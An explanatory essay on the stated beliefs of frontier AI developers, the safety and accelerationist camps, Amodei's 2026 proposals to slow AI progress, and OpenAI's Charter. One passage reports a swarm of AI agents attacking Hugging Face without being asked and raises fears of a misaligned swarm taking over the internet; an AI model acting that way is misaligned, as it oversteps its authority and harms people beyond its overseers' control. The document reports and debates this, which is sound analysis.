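# What AI developers say they believe: company positions from safety-focused to accelerationist

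## What does it mean for an AI company to have an ideology?

Frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability, have published missions, charters, safety rules and long essays by their chief executives. In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others describe what they want AI to do for humanity, what they fear from it and how fast they think it should advance.

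In September 2026 the companies' differences became a public quarrel in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, puts Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, among the leading opponents of a slowdown.

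### Ideology, mission, strategy and policy

An ideology is a connected set of beliefs about how the world works, what is good and what should therefore be done, which a group holds and uses to justify its actions. It differs from a list of opinions because someone who accepts the earlier beliefs comes under pressure to accept the later ones.

A company can have a mission without an ideology. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People who want AI as fast as possible and people who fear it could both endorse this mission, because it leaves open what would benefit humanity and what stands in the way.

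A business strategy is a plan for winning customers and money. Microsoft partners with OpenAI and has recently built its own AI tools, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. That is a reasonable hedge whatever one believes about humanity's future. A policy position is a view on what governments or the industry should do, such as Amodei's call for a global slowdown. People can hold the same position for different reasons. Some back limits on AI because they fear catastrophe, while The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that opponents suspect companies of wanting regulation to crush rivals.

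One critic, Sam (2026), thinks the leading companies have an ideology in the full sense. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic the belief that AI will inevitably surpass human abilities and have alien motives of its own, and that it will be humanity's downfall unless the labs shape those motives carefully. This belief counts as a full ideology because it includes a picture of the world, something to protect and a job for the company. But Sam ascribes it to many of the labs' earliest and most important technical staff, and whether it is a company's ideology also depends on whether the people who joined later share it.

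### The terms in the companies' promises

Much of what AI companies promise depends on what AGI means, and they do not agree on a definition. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes to show how far definitions vary. A system might pass this economic test but fall short of people in other kinds of thinking, or the reverse. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists an "illusion of consensus" among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, arguing that engineers can test a system with a specific use against standard principles, but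 nobody can properly test an undefined one for safety. If they are right, outsiders cannot check a promise of "safe AGI" until the company has said what would count as AGI.

The other terms have more settled meanings. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A model's weights are its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some developers publish them as open weights so that anyone can run and alter the model. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies.

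### Where companies state their values, and what holds them to it

A stated commitment is a value, goal or promise that a company has published or its leaders have declared on its behalf. Most appear in six kinds of document, which vary widely in how firmly they bind the company.

| Document | Example | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | OpenAI's pledge that AGI should benefit all of humanity | Little by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a declared public benefit against profit, but the public cannot sue to enforce it |
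| Charter | The OpenAI Charter of 2018 | Reputation; despite the name, it is separate from the company's legal articles |
| Leader's essay | Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown | The author's reputation |
| Safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's own procedures, which it can rewrite. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it |
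| Model constitution, which describes how a model should behave and what it should value | Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude | Anthropic uses the text in training, so it affects the product directly; customers have no right to enforce it |
| Prospectus, which a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public | The filing that precedes a stock market listing | Securities law; investors can sue over false or misleading statements |

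A company faces the heaviest penalties over its prospectus, but these are for inaccuracy. If it tells investors that it *may* put safety ahead of profit, it has warned them of a risk but has not promised the public that it will do so. Leaders' statements are among the weakest commitments. No rule obliged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to keep to his stated views on AI, for example. In 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and told the Senate that he favoured regulation of powerful models. By mid-2025, The New York Times notes, he was describing progress as gradual and manageable, and in September 2026 he said it might be time to slow down.

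The harms that a safety framework covers reveal something about a company's values. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) points out that companies write these frameworks internally, without public deliberation. The frameworks cover much the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control over AI. Most include no threshold at which discrimination would trigger safeguards, although Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere are exceptions. The omission does not prove indifference, since a company may deal with bias under another policy, but it does show which harms are grounds for holding a model back under the company's rules.

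### How the camps arose

The people who now disagree about AI share a past, which Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces to the Extropians, a mid-1990s internet mailing list whose members wanted technology to lift the limits on human life. Members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager; Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*; and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Justen works at a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety that is itself part of this history.

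Around 1998, Yudkowsky declared that his "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence starts to set the pace of progress. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. He now wants AI development to stop. The community around his blog grew into LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning. Its members call themselves rationalists and were discussing AGI long before most of the public had heard of it.

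He also helped start the race he now opposes. In 2010 he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis, the founders of DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon gave them their first major funding. Google later bought the company. OpenAI was founded in 2015, partly because its backers, including Elon Musk, did not trust Google with the technology.

Money for safety research came mostly from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reason to do the most good. EA began with global poverty and was slow to take up AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of what became Open Philanthropy, published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute. Four years later Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official area for grants, and it has since given more than $530 million to the cause. In 2021 seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's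 leaders to take safety seriously enough. Anthropic divided the safety camp. According to Justen, many in Yudkowsky's circle consider the company hypocritical, while many in Open Philanthropy's hope that a cautious company at the frontier might prevent a disaster.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared in late 2022 on Twitter, where an anonymous account argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour ever larger and smarter civilisations and that people should help this growth along. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a milder and more popular version of these ideas in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Justen presents the movement as a backlash against the warnings that followed ChatGPT, such as the 2023 open letter whose signatories called for a six-month pause. That explanation fits the manifesto better than e/acc, which by Justen's own dating appeared before those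 warnings.

Another group had formed in the 2010s around the harms of AI already in use, such as racial bias in facial recognition. Gebru, its best-known figure, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, sorted the debate into three factions. Texas Public Radio counted at least six for 2026, including a populist right that distrusts the technology companies around President Trump.

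### Three manifestos compared

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines strong versions of these worldviews through one foundational text from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, represents those who fear extinction, Andreessen represents the accelerationists, and DAIR represents the critics of present harms. The paper analyses each text for its vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

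| | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, manifesto (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development | Intelligence, energy and wealth grow together without limit | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first; AI labs are not serious enough about the danger | Markets reward builders and so benefit everyone; regulators get in the way | Communities share authority, and researchers pay those who take part |
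| Science and technology | A source of great progress that could pass out of human hands | The answer to every material problem | A political activity, in which not building is sometimes right |
| Human choice | A narrow window for a global "off switch" | Prosperity, provided that markets stay free | Deeper inequality, unless communities organise against it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding, which concerns the last row, is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each presents a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. The two researchers prefer a pragmatic approach, in which governments watch what AI does and adjust. "Deterministic" may be too strong, because a forecast that something will happen unless people act leaves room for action, and nearly every call to action has that form. The more useful result is that the texts differ on who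 should act. MIRI looks to governments acting together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR to affected communities.

Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. Its three texts are enough to show that each worldview is coherent and where the worldviews conflict, but not how many people hold them or how much members of a camp disagree among themselves. They also chose texts written in the style of a manifesto, a genre that favors certainty, so the certainty they found is unsurprising. None of the three texts is by a frontier developer. A company that needs to keep the support of customers, regulators and thousands of employees has reasons to write more guardedly than a research institute or an investor writing a blog.

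### One family of ideas, or several?

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. Transhumanism favours using technology to enhance human beings. Extropianism and cosmism, which are nearly synonymous, promote settling space and creating minds unlike ours. Singularitarianism is the belief that superhuman machine intelligence will arrive fairly soon. The others are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the framework behind much of the drive for AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, that the discriminatory attitudes of that tradition persist in the movement, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies escape accountability.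 Torres considers the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists a family dispute, since their visions of the future are "more or less identical".

The history gives this argument some support, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg did belong to the same mailing list. Brennan strongly opposes the argument in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, but grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can only disagree as they do because they share several assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to decide the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take liberal democracy for granted.

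Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues more bluntly that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones. This is a good objection to the claim that all these people hold a single ideology. It does not refute the claim that their ideas have a common origin, but a common origin is weak evidence of what anyone believes now. Yudkowsky went from wanting the Singularity at once to wanting AI research stopped while keeping many of the same premises, so knowing that a company's founders grew up on these ideas does not reveal whether they will favor speeding up AI or slowing it down.

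### Five questions on one line

People commonly arrange AI companies on a line from safety to acceleration. This combines five questions: how large the risk is, how fast development should go, who should build AI, whether developers should publish their models' weights, and what the state should do. The answers often go together, though they do not have to. For example, someone who expects AI to cause human extinction will usually want development to slow down.

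Musk has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20 percent, yet he founded an AI company, xAI. Yudkowsky and many of Anthropic's supporters agree that the danger is grave but disagree over whether a careful company should build the technology. Gebru and other critics of AI's present harms doubt the extinction scenarios but still want strict regulation.

Fears about AI can lead people to oppose or support open weights. Someone worried about terrorists will want the most capable models kept closed, while someone worried about a few companies holding too much power may see publication as protection. Accelerationists often make the second argument and accuse large companies of using safety rules against smaller firms and open-source developers.

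People who agree that AI development needs restraint still disagree about the role of the state. At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted to slow development and cut China off from American AI. Those who want faster development also disagree among themselves about policy abroad. Justen describes a "tech right" that opposes regulation at home and would sell American chips widely, and national security hawks who want strict export controls.

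Sorting people on a single scale gives odd results. The New York Times placed Amodei in "slow down" and Hassabis in "in the middle", although Hassabis had publicly supported Amodei's essay and said only that the details still needed work.

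## Why do safety-focused companies build the technology they warn about?

Safety-focused companies say that reducing catastrophic AI risk is a main reason they exist. Anthropic, the best-known example, also trains and sells some of the most capable AI models. Its leaders defend this as a bet that powerful AI will arrive with or without them, and that the outcome will be safer if one of the leading developers is careful. Some of their harshest critics have most of the same fears about AI.

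### What Anthropic says it believes

Anthropic published its first full statement of its beliefs, "Core Views on AI Safety", in March 2023. The company expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and warned that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It did not claim to know how hard that problem was. If the problem proved easy, existing techniques would almost be enough. If it proved hard but solvable, a large research effort could prevent a catastrophe. If it proved unsolvable, Anthropic said, its job would be to collect the evidence and persuade the world not to build such systems.

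"Core Views" also gave a practical reason for training large models. Anthropic expected some safety problems to appear only in very capable systems, so researchers could not study those problems without access to such a system. But the company worried about speeding up progress, so it kept the first version of its model Claude, trained in spring 2022, for research. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

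Anthropic's mission, according to the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. The company admits that its position is peculiar, because it thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and develops it anyway. It calls this a "calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Anthropic says commercial success helps its mission because revenue pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms, but it does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

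Over 2026 Amodei asked governments for more and more, but the bet stayed the same. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He rejected "doomerism", meaning the belief that disaster is certain and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the essay was worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings.

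By June, Amodei wanted binding law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained that Anthropic had until then mostly backed transparency rules, such as California's SB 53, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might miss them. He believed that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had ended that uncertainty. He proposed that governments regulate frontier models like aircraft. Independent testers would check each one for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. He added that governments might need harsher measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would again be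 accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for slower AI progress, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

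Amodei saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the work he wants done in that time: better monitoring and containment, research on alignment, methods for seeing what happens inside a model, and more reliable tests.

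His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

### The law Amodei proposed in November

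Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the rules would cover only frontier companies. States could pass laws stricter than the federal one, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collected objections from safety researchers and politicians. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of the principles but doubted that they would constrain companies.

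| Principle | What the law would require | Objection or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents | A company acting in bad faith could game the reports (Mowshowitz) |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed testers examine each model, and regulators can block its release, training or internal use | Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become (Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, in Common Dreams) |
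| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors do in banks | Companies that already host evaluators have not given them all the access they promised (Mowshowitz) |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | For 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models, except in safety work | The wait is too short to stop a dramatic acceleration (Andrew Yoon of CivAI, in Common Dreams) |
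| Pacing the frontier | Regulators block models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety | Amodei gives no values for the thresholds (Diario TI) |

The speed limit is the newest idea here. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, knew of no earlier proposal like it from the head of a frontier company. Amodei found it hard to decide where to draw the line. AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs, such as writing code to filter training data, and he sees no harm in that. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or able to follow. A waiting period falls between these extremes, letting companies use AI in research but giving people time to examine each new model before it helps make another.

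Anthropic immediately adopted a version of the rule as an experiment, but the wait is only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström calculated that humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days if Anthropic lost control of its models after six more generations and all progress stopped during each wait.

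The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days. Amodei had said in September that a year or two would make a great difference. On these assumptions, the law would just reach that range, and Anthropic's own experiment would fall far short. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep improving the next model themselves during a wait, with help from older models.

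### The argument for building at the frontier

Anthropic's case for its own existence has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever abstains.
2. Companies at the frontier shape safety research, industry norms and law.
3. A careful company uses that position better than the company that would otherwise hold it.
4. The good that it does outweighs the speed that its entry adds to the race.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a safety-focused company never exists, and that its entry speeds up the race and raises the risk to 23%. The company then uses its influence to make everyone's AI safer. If this cuts the risk by a tenth, the risk falls to 20.7% (23% × 0.9), and the world would have been better off without the company. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the risk falls to 18.4%, and the company has done good.

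To break even, the company's influence must cut the 23% total risk by 3/23, or about 13%. In general, if the risk without the company is *p* and its entry adds *d*, its influence must remove a share of the total risk greater than *d* / (*p* + *d*) to leave the world safer. Most of the 23% may come from rivals' models, so the company can succeed only by changing what its rivals do as well as behaving well itself.

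Anyone who distrusts the existing developers can also make this argument. OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of Google, and Anthropic partly out of distrust of OpenAI. If four companies enter for this reason and each adds three percentage points to the risk, it rises from 20% to 32%, and together they must cut it by 37.5% to bring it back to 20%. Each founder might still think the bet is reasonable if they consider only their own company.

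### Would powerful AI arrive anyway?

According to Quartz, Amodei argued in his January essay that the rewards of AI are so large that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. If so, one company's decision to abstain would change the race little. Amodei also gives a geopolitical reason. In his June essay, he wrote that a country without powerful AI facing one that had it might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In his view, a democracy that stopped alone would hand that advantage to authoritarian states.

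The effect of abstaining depends largely on who abstains. One company's withdrawal might change little, but a law could bind all American developers, and a treaty could bind China as well. People who want governments to restrict AI development therefore don't need to show that Anthropic could stop it by closing. MIRI, for example, wants governments to impose a halt. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States and to pause other advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

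Amodei replies that a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others do, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and suspects he would not. The answer matters because Anthropic's constitution justifies the company's work by saying that powerful AI may be coming regardless. Someone who would want to build it even if everyone else agreed to stop has a different justification, based on the benefits and on confidence in the company's methods.

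Rivalry with China once seemed a reason to go as fast as possible, but Amodei now thinks the United States has room for some delay if it tightens its controls on chips. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the whole approach. It cites dangers that Amodei himself lists, such as swarms of armed drones and a surveillance state that sees everything, alongside his belief that his company must help the United States stay ahead. Amodei does not assume that democracies will behave well. In June he called for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and for courts or review panels to have an "off switch" for military ones. He prefers democracies only if they adopt such limits before they have the technology, and he admits that legislation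 is slow.

Amodei also says that the belief in inevitable doom is "self-fulfilling". The belief that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling too, if every developer builds it because they expect the others to.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei calls his theory of influence the "race to the top", by which he means competition over safety practices. He says expressly that it is not a plan to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. In his theory, Anthropic adopts a safety practice and shows that a company can follow it and still succeed. Rivals then copy the practice because they want the same employees, customers and press.

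Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to recruits.

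Embedded evaluators offer a better test of Amodei's theory, because outsiders could watch what happened. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and the White House then advocated similar steps in an accord with the industry. The theory predicts this sequence, but OpenAI had also just had a serious security failure and had its own reasons to seek outside checks. OpenAI's later proposals are similarly uncertain evidence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards on the same day that Amodei published his second essay, but both companies may have been responding to the same frightening events that year.

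Amodei does not think this kind of competition is enough. According to Diario TI, he accepts that one company that ignores good practice could endanger the public, so he wants compulsory rules. Much of step 2 therefore depends on law rather than example, and law is the area where Anthropic's critics trust the company least.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that companies would offer Congress a weak federal standard that overrode stronger state laws. They recalled that technology companies had responded to calls for bans on facial recognition by supporting mild regulation. In Washington state, they noted, many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use, but the state passed a Microsoft-backed law with optional audits. Amodei's demand that federal law be a minimum answers this objection in principle. Charlie Bullock of the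 think tank LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, praises the essay but says that Anthropic's lobbying so far has been at odds with it.

Research is the other form of influence, and some critics think that safety research inside AI companies does harm. Their best example is a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which Amodei helped to develop at OpenAI in 2017 as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Paul Christiano, the lead author of that work, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly and that more advanced safety techniques build on it. The same research can both speed up AI and make it safer, so its overall effect is hard to estimate. In the worked example, it would increase both *d* and the share of risk that the company removes.

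Westover and Sheffield fear that testing each model will let companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If safety work makes governments and the public less willing to stop a project that they ought to stop, improving the tests could leave people worse off. Amodei would have to answer that a model can fail the tests. His proposal would give regulators the power to block training, but that requires a threshold for failure, which he has not yet suggested.

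### Is a careful company careful enough?

Step 3 only requires Anthropic to be better than the company that would replace it. That is a low standard, and Anthropic may well meet it. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead several times for its mission, and he can now cite a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. He also points to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its purpose, though he thinks neither companies nor governments should have full control of AI.

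MIRI objects that the comparison does not matter. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow AI systems by training and do not understand what results, so a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whatever its makers intended. In the terms of the example, they put the risk close to 100% and the share that a careful company could remove close to zero. If they are right, being more cautious than one's rivals barely reduces the risk, while any added speed leaves governments less time to stop development.

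Amodei rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says that careful training, close inspection and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and notes that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that good safeguards handle most problems with today's systems, but says it does not follow that they will work on systems much more capable than the people supervising them. He finds the promise to stop if safety proves impossible similarly unsupported, because Amodei has not explained what evidence would convince him or how he would recognise it in time.

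This is a serious weakness, because that promise separates Anthropic's position from a plan to build AI in all circumstances. Anthropic described its pessimistic case in 2023, but it would be easier to believe that the company would act on it if it had also described what results would show that the world is in that case.

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, objected to the race itself. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and that faster racing made a timely solution less likely. A company that truly wanted to be responsible, he argued, would still face rivals who cut corners to catch up, and this would push everyone to go faster. On Adler's view, a careful company may enter the race more cautious than the company that would otherwise take its place, then become more like that company with each year of competition.

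Amodei concedes much of this. He calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", and he has asked for laws and outside evaluators that would constrain Anthropic along with everyone else. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. Someone who doubts the company's restraint can agree with him that regulation is needed and still ask why Anthropic should keep building AI before that regulation exists.

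### The cost of speed, and the case for stopping alone

On step 4, Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that a leading company also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing on both safety and capabilities, and draws rivals into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks getting rivals to raise theirs is not worth accelerating the field, especially since Amodei admits that a company in second place can still influence others.

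That admission matters for the worked example, because a company a few months behind the leader needs to achieve far less to justify itself if it has most of the influence and adds much less speed. Anthropic did something like this in 2022, when it held Claude back. By 2026 it was at the front. Its case for leading rather than following closely has to rest on the extra influence that leading brings, which Amodei doesn't estimate.

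Whether Anthropic should stop now is a separate question from whether it should have started, because stopping would not undo the acceleration it has already caused. Häggström supports a position its advocates call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote against SURA in November 2026, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied in its favour.

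Roger Dearnaley argues against stopping alone in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the decisive systems quickly, and a 60% chance if one of its rivals does. On those numbers, he argues, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, so it is rational to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone.

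Dearnaley's numbers overstate how much Anthropic's leaving would raise the risk, because Anthropic cannot be sure of getting there first. If it has a one-in-three chance, the risk is about 33% with Anthropic in the race and 40% without it. A public stop would then be worthwhile if the shock cut the remaining risk by a sixth, for example by persuading Congress to act. Nobody knows whether it would. It would be extraordinary for a leading AI company to close its laboratory out of fear, but a government might equally decide that it had lost a cautious voice and carry on. The critics are right, though, that a company that stops keeps some influence, whereas Dearnaley's calculation assumes it loses all of it.

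Jacob Coxon accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, an objection that better risk estimates would not fully resolve. Even if Anthropic's entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 18.4%, the company is taking part in an activity that might kill people who never agreed to it. Doctors may not test a drug on patients without their consent, even when they expect it to help. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used and that slower progress would leave time for public debate. Under his plan, however, companies keep building AI during that debate.

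### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, accepted that safety-minded people should build superintelligence but rejected Anthropic's way of doing it. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing until it had built one, to protect safety and research from short-term commercial pressure. They also said that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

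The plan addresses Adler's worry, since a company with no customers has no product launch to rush. But it gives up nearly everything in Anthropic's step 2, because a company that releases nothing cannot show that safe products sell and gives rivals few practices to copy. SSI also still depends on investors. It raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and its investors will expect a return eventually, even if they have agreed to wait. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever became chief executive.

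Sutskever has since become less sure about going straight to superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, partly because the work could take a long time and partly because he saw value in the public seeing powerful AI as it develops. He said that people find it hard to imagine such systems and that seeing them would change how companies and governments behave. Even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, he expected to release the technology gradually. SSI had not yet released a product. Sutskever had moved somewhat closer to the view, long held by Anthropic's leaders, that a company must release AI to influence how the world handles it.

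## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft combine fast development with promises of caution?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also promise caution, but they justify building AI more by its benefits than by its dangers. They develop it quickly, and many of their promises concern a later stage, when AI is more capable or a rival has pulled ahead. Such promises restrain a company only if someone can tell when that stage has come.

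### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission and then sets out four principles. OpenAI intends to build AGI itself, but will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so.

OpenAI promises, under "broadly distributed benefits", to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says its primary fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, is to humanity. Company directors normally owe that duty to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI expected to need a lot of money, so it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.

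Under "long-term safety", OpenAI promises to do safety research and encourage other developers to use it. Under "technical leadership", it argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI, because a group that only campaigned for safety would have too little influence. Anthropic's founders later made much the same argument for their own company. The "cooperative orientation" principle covers working with other institutions and sharing research. In 2018, OpenAI was publishing most of its research, but it warned in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

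Trying to lead in AI development can conflict with safety, since a developer that tries to stay ahead makes the others hurry. OpenAI addressed this by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

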